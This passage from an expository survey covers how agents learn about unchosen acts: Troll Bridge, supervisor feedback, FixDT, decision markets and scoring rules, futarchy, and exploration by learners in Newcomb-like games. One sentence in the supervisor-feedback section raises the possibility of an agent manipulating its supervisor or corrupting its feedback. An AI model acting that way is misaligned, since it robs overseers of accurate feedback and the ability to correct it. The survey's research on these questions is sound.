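Bunthut repeated the argument inside X. Suppose X proves that crossing would bring −10, and suppose the agent crosses. The agent crosses only if X has also proved that crossing would bring a better result, so X is inconsistent and the troll blows up the bridge. If Löb's theorem holds for X, then X proves that crossing would bring −10. X can avoid this result only if it lacks some form of reasoning that arithmetic has. Bunthut asked why, in that case, we shouldn't use the weaker logic for everything and drop the second system.

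Demski replied that X, the restrictive theory, could be extremely weak. It would place so few constraints on counterfactuals, which may even violate logic, that the argument's steps could not be carried out in X. The agent could still use ordinary logic for everything except choosing its act.

Bunthut had anticipated part of this reply, suggesting that a system that does not work by proofs might still learn to do something much like logic, and that a troll could then target whatever corresponded to inconsistency in it. Demski agreed that this was a serious concern. A market with no logic built in has no Troll Bridge problem at first, but it acquires one if its traders come to believe strongly in something like arithmetic. His own proposal could fail in the same way if the wrong traders started with most of the money. He was trying to define rationality broadly enough to permit crossing, and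 had no proposal that would require it.

They then disagreed about what a good method of learning would do. Bunthut observed that nobody had identified a faulty inference in the argument, so a method that learned to make good inferences should learn to make these. Demski thought he could identify one. The agent infers that one thing would not happen if another did from the fact that the two are not both true. The proof establishes that the agent does not both cross and receive 10, but this is true of any agent that stays at home, even one that would have received 10 by crossing.

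Bunthut thought this only restated the proposal to use counterfactuals, which his own version of the argument already did throughout. He granted that an agent that starts out believing crossing is worth 10 will cross and find that it was right. But an agent that starts out believing crossing would bring −10 will never cross, and is also right, because the bridge would blow up if it did. Both agents succeed only because somebody gave them suitable beliefs at the start.

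This criticism of the illustration with two matching expectations is fair, because the illustration shows that a rational agent can cross but not how it would learn to. Demski's reply about experiments would help the pessimistic agent only if the troll accepted experimenting as a reason to cross. The agent would cross to gain information, expecting to lose 10 in that round, and the problem as stated does not determine whether the troll would consider this a dumb reason. If the troll did, the agent's first experiment would confirm its pessimistic expectation.

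### Feedback from a person

A theorem of Eisenstat's concerns "tiling", the question of when an agent would want its successors, or its own later self, to keep its decision procedure. The theorem requires feedback on counterfactuals, which a solitary agent cannot get. In connection with the theorem, Demski suggests that a human supervisor could give feedback on unchosen acts.

Besides being sparse, the feedback would be hard to put into a useful form. Demski has heard from other researchers that people are not good at assigning numerical rewards. He expects them to be worse at judging the full value of an act, since they would have to foresee everything it leads to. He also considers asking for upper and lower limits on an act's value, which a supervisor could narrow over time, but calls this unrealistic. People find it easier to approve or disapprove of an act. But an agent given this kind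 of feedback relies less on its own world model and planning, so approval is a poor way to improve its counterfactuals.

A supervisor who knew which acts were disastrous could warn the agent before it experimented, making learning safer. Demski also allowed for supervisors who are wrong at first and improve as they think, and suggested treating the supervisor as a logical inductor. The approach assumes that the agent does not manipulate the supervisor or corrupt the feedback, and he did not expect it to solve that problem.

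The troll's response at Troll Bridge depends on why the agent crosses, so if the agent chose not to cross, the supervisor would have to decide what its reason for crossing would have been. The bridge would have exploded if the agent had crossed because of the chicken rule, but the agent would have crossed safely if it had wanted the 10. The supervisor could report either result without being wrong about how the bridge works.

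### Demski's later work

In 2021 Demski considered the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", provided the mathematics worked out, but said he had not yet constructed a way out of Troll Bridge. He told a commenter that he should have phrased the claim more modestly, though he remained fairly confident that some version would succeed. A later commenter offered a theory meant to avoid the Dutch book and cross the bridge. That commenter had not fully formalised the theory, had no account of how an agent would learn its counterfactuals, and thought that the choice it led to in Newcomb's problem would depend on the setup.

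Demski took a different approach in *FixDT* (2023), which develops ideas he credits mainly to Garrabrant and Eisenstat. The theory covers agents whose probabilities affect the world. For example, a robot's motor might turn on whenever the robot thinks it probably will. The robot should hold only probabilities that are accurate when it holds them, which Demski calls fixed points, and it should choose the fixed point with the best results. Acts are then no longer a separate category, since the robot turns on the motor by expecting it to turn on.

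The difficulty with unchosen acts recurs here. Suppose the motor stays off if the robot is sure it will stay off, and turns on if the robot is sure it will turn on. On a false hypothesis, the motor would not turn on even if the robot were sure it would. This hypothesis moves the robot's probability halfway towards "off", wherever it starts. If the hypothesis has enough influence, the robot settles on "off" and the motor stays off. The true and false hypotheses both predict this, so the false one loses no credibility. Demski notes that this is very similar to the rich trader's trick with refunded bets.

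He saw hope only in cases where a small change in the robot's probabilities has effects that move them back towards the fixed point. A reviewer of the post later sketched how an agent might learn which of two devices it controls in such cases, and confirmed that the method fails when the effects move the probabilities away from the fixed point.

*FixDT* does not return to the restrictive theory, supply its missing axioms or work out the basic contract. For simplicity, it assumes that there is a true answer to how the world would respond to each probability, though Demski calls this assumption metaphysically questionable and hopes to remove it. He does not withdraw his 2021 view in the paper, but he still treats learning about untaken acts as an open problem. He names Caspar Oesterheld's decision markets as one of the best remedies, perhaps the best, but does not propose a specific way to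 combine them with his own theory.

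## Paying only for acts that are performed

If bets pay out only on the act the agent performs, nobody has to determine what another act would have brought. But as Garrabrant's example of a rich trader shows, an absurd price for bets on an act can last forever unless the agent sometimes performs that act. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in decision markets, which Demski mentioned in 2023 as a possible solution to his own difficulty.

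A decision market, proposed by the economist Robin Hanson in 1999, uses betting prices to make a choice. The organiser opens one market for each option, where people bet on how well that option will turn out, and then picks the option with the best forecast. Bets on the rejected options are void.

### How a forecaster can profit from a lie

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The markets put developer A's chance at 60 per cent and developer B's at 80 per cent. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70 per cent. If the expert corrects only the forecast for A, the manager still hires B, the market on A is void, and the expert earns nothing. But if the expert also lowers B's forecast to, say, 65 per cent, the manager hires A and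 pays the expert for the correction. The expert loses nothing by lying about B, because the market on B is now void.

Suppose the manager pays $100 times a logarithmic score like the one in the self-resolving market described earlier. The correction is then worth an average of $100 × [0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4)] ≈ $2.16.

An expert who works alone can also gain by lying. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson 2024) retells an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). One option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The expert's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If the expert is honest, the decision maker picks the better option and the expert scores −0.69 on average. If the expert claims that the better option succeeds only 20 per cent of the time, the decision maker picks the worse one and the expert scores −0.56 on average, because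 that option's result is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this problem if the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast.

### Choosing at random and adjusting the payments

Chen and colleagues' remedy has two parts. The decision maker gives every option some chance of being picked, and divides the payment for each forecast by the probability of the option that it concerns. Suppose the manager hires the developer with the better forecast 90 per cent of the time and the other one 10 per cent of the time. The expert's average earnings are:

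| | Honest about both developers | Pushes B down to 65 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Manager always follows the forecasts, and other bets are void | $0 | $2.16 |
| Manager follows them 90 per cent of the time and adjusts payments | $2.16 | −$3.26 |

An honest expert now has only a 10 per cent chance of being paid for the correction to A, but the payment is ten times as large, so the expert still earns $2.16 on average. Lying about B costs the expert $5.42 on average, however unlikely the manager is to hire B, so the expert can no longer gain by influencing the choice.

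Chen and colleagues also proved that a payment rule can make honesty strictly the best policy only if every option has some chance of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about an option that the decision maker will certainly reject, a given report would earn either expert the same amount on average, so no payment rule can make each strictly prefer their own honest report.

The adjustment makes payments erratic. With a 10 per cent chance of hiring A, the expert's correction earns $154 if the manager hires A and A finishes on time, and costs $288 if A is late. With a 1 per cent chance, the figures are $1,542 and $2,877. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) looks for an alternative because of these swings and the large losses the organiser risks. An organiser with a fixed budget can find each option's smallest safe probability by dividing the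 largest unadjusted payment by the budget. If that payment is $100 and the budget is $10,000, the option needs at least a 1 per cent chance. The organiser must also keep the promise to choose at random. Chen and colleagues doubt that a real manager would hire the slower developer just because the draw required it.

### Paying for advice

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how a firm should pay an expert whose recommendation it will always follow. Paying for an accurate forecast of the outcome is a mistake, because the expert may then recommend a bad act whose outcome is easier to predict. Suppose the best act leads to one of four equally likely outcomes and a bad act leads to one outcome for certain. Under a common scoring rule, an honest forecast scores 1/4 on average for the best act and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad act. Oesterheld and Conitzer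 prove that, apart from the recommendation itself, the firm can strictly reward the expert for honestly reporting the recommended act's expected value, but nothing else about its outcome.

The payment schemes that work amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the result. For example, suppose each share pays whatever the agent receives in the Newcomb game. The first share costs 50 cents, and each further share costs $1 more than the last. An expert who recommends one-boxing and expects it to bring $10 buys ten shares for $50 and receives $100. An expert who recommends two-boxing and expects $1 buys one share and makes 50 cents. The firm can infer the expert's forecast from the number of shares bought, and never needs an estimate of what the rejected act would have brought.

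However, the expert now faces Newcomb's problem too. An expert who reasons causally expects every share to pay $1 more if the agent two-boxes. The shares give the expert the same interests as the agent, but that does not help if the agent is unsure how to value an act.

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that when several experts advise the firm, it should not let them sell shares short, because someone who profits from a poor result has a reason to bring it about. The ban removes a benefit of ordinary markets, where sceptics can correct a price that is too high by selling short.

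Hudson still asks for forecasts about every option, but makes the experts compete. Each expert's score is their own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. An expert then gains nothing by steering the decision maker towards a predictable option, because that makes everyone's forecasts easier. The decision maker goes by the most favourable forecast for each option. Suppose one of two experts in Othman and Sandholm's example falsely gives the better option a 20 per cent chance, while the other honestly gives it 50. The decision maker still picks the better option, and the liar scores −0.22. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium the decision maker picks the best option and all the experts are honest about it.

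Forecasts for rejected options don't affect these scores, so an expert can lie slightly about one without penalty, but a wild lie is risky because a rival can make the option look good enough for the decision maker to pick it and then beat the liar on accuracy. Hudson also describes a stricter rule, under which the decision maker picks an option the experts disagree about whenever there is one. This gives the experts a reason to be honest about every option, but the proof relies heavily on all of them knowing the true probabilities. The rule would not reveal the dispute between the two hypotheses in the Newcomb game, because careful believers in either hypothesis would make the same forecasts, $10 if the agent one-boxes and $1 if it two-boxes.

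### Observing a decision and making one

Hanson has also proposed governing by decision markets, a system he calls futarchy. In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objected in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that such markets estimate the wrong quantity. If A has a 90 per cent probability given B, people who *observe* B should be 90 per cent confident of A, but A might not be 90 per cent likely if somebody *did* B. The health measure that governments approve only when many people are dying is an example.

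Hanson replied in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If a coin toss decides whether a government adopts the measure, the death rate does not influence the decision, and the two groups of cases become comparable. The later *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes decision markets as following a form of evidential decision theory, and notes that Oesterheld made this point in 2017 with an example based on Newcomb's problem.

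Dynomight's objection is the one two-boxers make to conditional expectations. Hanson's reply works for a health measure because the number of people dying does not depend on how a future coin lands. But in Newcomb's problem, the contents of the big box may depend on whether the predictor can foresee the coin.

### A random draw in the Newcomb game

Suppose the agent uses a random draw in each round to choose between one-boxing, with probability 0.9, and two-boxing, with probability 0.1. A claim on two-boxing pays the agent's payoff divided by 0.1 if the agent two-boxes, and nothing otherwise. A claim on one-boxing works the same way, with 0.9 in place of 0.1. If the agent doesn't perform the act, the claim closes and the buyer gets no refund.

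If the predictor foresees every draw, the claim on one-boxing pays $10/0.9, or $11.11, in nine rounds out of ten, for an average of $10. The claim on two-boxing pays $1/0.1, or $10, in the tenth round, for an average of $1. If the predictor knows only the odds, the contents of the big box do not vary with the draw, and two-boxing earns a dollar more:

| What the predictor does | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing |
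|---|---|---|
| Foresees every draw | $10 | $1 |
| Knows only the odds, and always fills the big box | $10 | $11 |
| Knows only the odds, and always leaves it empty | $0 | $1 |

A two-boxer can dismiss the first row as a badly run trial. Randomisation shows what a treatment causes only if the draw is independent of everything else that affects the result, and here the agents who drew two-boxing all faced an empty box. A one-boxer can dismiss the other two rows because they describe an agent whose act the predictor failed to foresee, and in the Newcomb game the predictor never fails. Even someone who accepts the logical hypothesis expects an unforeseen two-boxer to receive $11 when the box is full. The random draw is therefore not a neutral test. Deciding whether the predictor can foresee the draw has the same effect as deciding whether to settle the bet by rerunning the game or by opening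 the box.

Garrabrant described how an agent that experiments at random can learn to give up the larger prize. The agent again chooses between the 5 and the 10, but it also receives 100 times the market's probability that it will take the 5. The market knows as much as the agent does, but cannot foresee when the agent will experiment. If the agent tries the less attractive act 1 per cent of the time, the payoffs are:

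| | Takes the 5 | Takes the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent usually takes the 5 | 104 | 109 |
| Agent usually takes the 10 | 6 | 11 |

Whatever the agent usually does, taking the 10 in its experiments brings 5 more than taking the 5. It learns to take the 10 and receives about 11 a round, when it could have had 104 by usually taking the 5. The market can predict an act the agent chooses because it looks best, but not the same act when the experimenting rule requires it. For the same reason, such an agent will learn to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The opponent does not predict the agent's random defections, so they earn more than cooperating.

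Garrabrant noted that with a much more powerful predictor that foresees the experiments, trying the 5 earns the large reward and trying the 10 loses it. An agent facing a weaker predictor might therefore experiment on a schedule that the predictor can work out. But *Predictable Exploration* points out that the agent can then work out the schedule too. In a round when the agent already knows that it will two-box, its conditional expectation for one-boxing may be undefined or badly wrong.

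An agent could also limit the danger of disastrous acts by experimenting less and less often. But according to *A difficulty with density zero exploration*, a logical inductor cannot guarantee that the experiments continue forever if the agent has to wait a very long time to learn which rounds were experiments.

### An auction of promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a learner that needs neither random draws nor payoffs for unchosen acts, which their theory leaves undefined. In each round, the agent chooses an act and estimates what it will earn. It draws on a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an act and promises a reward for it. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

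- In the long run, its estimates do not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by doing what it recommends, and the total shortfall between the promises and the rewards in those tests grows without limit.

The agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction each round. Every hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round. The allowances shrink over time, but their total grows without limit, so a hypothesis that has lost its money can eventually afford another test.

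In the Newcomb game, suppose one hypothesis recommends one-boxing and promises $10, while another recommends two-boxing and promises $11. To win a round, the second must bid more than $10, but it then receives only $1. It soon runs out of money and has to save up its allowance before it can win again. The first pays $10 and receives $10, so it can keep bidding, and the agent comes to one-box in almost every round. If the second hypothesis receives an allowance of 1/*n* in round *n*, for example, with rewards scaled so that $11 counts as 1, it can afford to win fewer than twenty of the first million rounds.

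More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if the agent can easily identify an act that always earns at least a certain amount when performed, its long-run average will be at least that amount. The auction also defeats the rich trader in the choice between $5 and $10, because a hypothesis can win by promising more than the others but cannot bet against an act. Pessimism about the $10 makes no difference once another hypothesis promises $10 for taking it and has the money to bid.

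After this agent has learned to one-box, it has no record of what two-boxing would have brought in those rounds, only of rare tests in which two-boxing earned $1. A careful believer in the physical hypothesis would promise $1 for two-boxing instead of $11, and lose the auction. The agent one-boxes in either case and never has to decide which counterfactual is true.

Researchers often judge learners by their regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best act would have earned. Calculating regret requires a payoff for the unchosen act. Oesterheld and colleagues show a consequence of this in a version of Newcomb's problem where an agent one-boxes with probability p. One-boxing is worth 1/4 + p/2, and two-boxing is worth p/4 more.

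| p | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimises regret always two-boxes and earns the least. It avoids regret by making sure that the act it rejects is worth little.

### Learners that average their past payoffs

A simple reinforcement learner uses each act's past payoffs to estimate what that act earns. It usually performs the act with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. If the predictor foresees every act, including these experiments, the learner finds that one-boxing earns $10 and two-boxing earns $1, so it one-boxes.

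In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study a predictor that knows the learner's policy (the probability of each act) but not the result of each random draw. They consider this more realistic for a computer program, since reading its code can reveal the probabilities without revealing every draw. They compare it to self-driving cars. If a car drives cautiously on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers don't know which days are which, caution may look best. But once other drivers learn that the cars are always cautious, they may start cutting them off.

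With this predictor, one-boxing in the small Newcomb game is worth 10p dollars on average and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10p, which are the physical hypothesis's prices. Bell and colleagues proved that a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if it keeps trying every act, becomes ever more likely to pick the act with the highest estimate, and has estimates that become accurate once its policy settles. A ratifiable policy uses only acts that still look best while the learner follows it, which in Newcomb's problem means two-boxing. A learner that settles there values two-boxing at $1 and one-boxing at $0. Both values are accurate, because the big box is empty when the learner tries one-boxing, but the learner earns only $1 a round.

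In Death in Damascus, a learner that nearly always picks the act with the higher estimate never settles, because the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which such a learner cannot do.

A learner in the Newcomb game can also avoid settling on one policy, and earn more as a result. Suppose it has one-boxed for a long time, averaging about $10, and then tries two-boxing for the first time. It receives $11, so it switches to two-boxing. The predictor responds to the new policy by leaving the big box empty, and the next round earns $1. The learner's average for two-boxing drops to $6, and it goes back to one-boxing. It needs nine more experiments with two-boxing, at $11 each, to bring that average above $10 again. One more round of deliberate two-boxing then lowers the average below $10.

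This learner one-boxes in nearly every round and values two-boxing at about $10, the average of nine payoffs of $11 and one of $1. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' theorem because the policy keeps changing. But no single round of two-boxing pays $10, and a learner that had started out two-boxing could have continued to two-box forever.

A learner that stops experimenting can also settle on one-boxing. For this to happen, its estimate for two-boxing must be low when it stops, and no later payoff will correct that estimate.

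The learner could instead assign a value to each whole policy. It would then choose "always one-box", which earns $10, over "always two-box", which earns $1. Bell and colleagues report that in earlier studies such learners usually converged on the choice that evidential decision theory recommends. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result about ratifiable policies as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

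Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, proposed a different way to form beliefs about acts that an agent does not perform. For each act, the agent tells the traders to suppose that it will perform that act, and their trades produce a full set of forecasts. The agent then performs the act with the best forecast. Only the trades for the performed act affect the traders' later budgets. A trader who has done well on performed acts therefore gains influence over the forecasts for all the others, so experience with one act can shape what the agent believes about another.

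The scheme does not ensure that those beliefs are right, because a trader still loses nothing on a false forecast about an act the agent never performs, as with Garrabrant's rich trader. Benson-Tilsen thought the scheme probably suffers from false counterfactuals of this kind, and offered it as a natural starting point.
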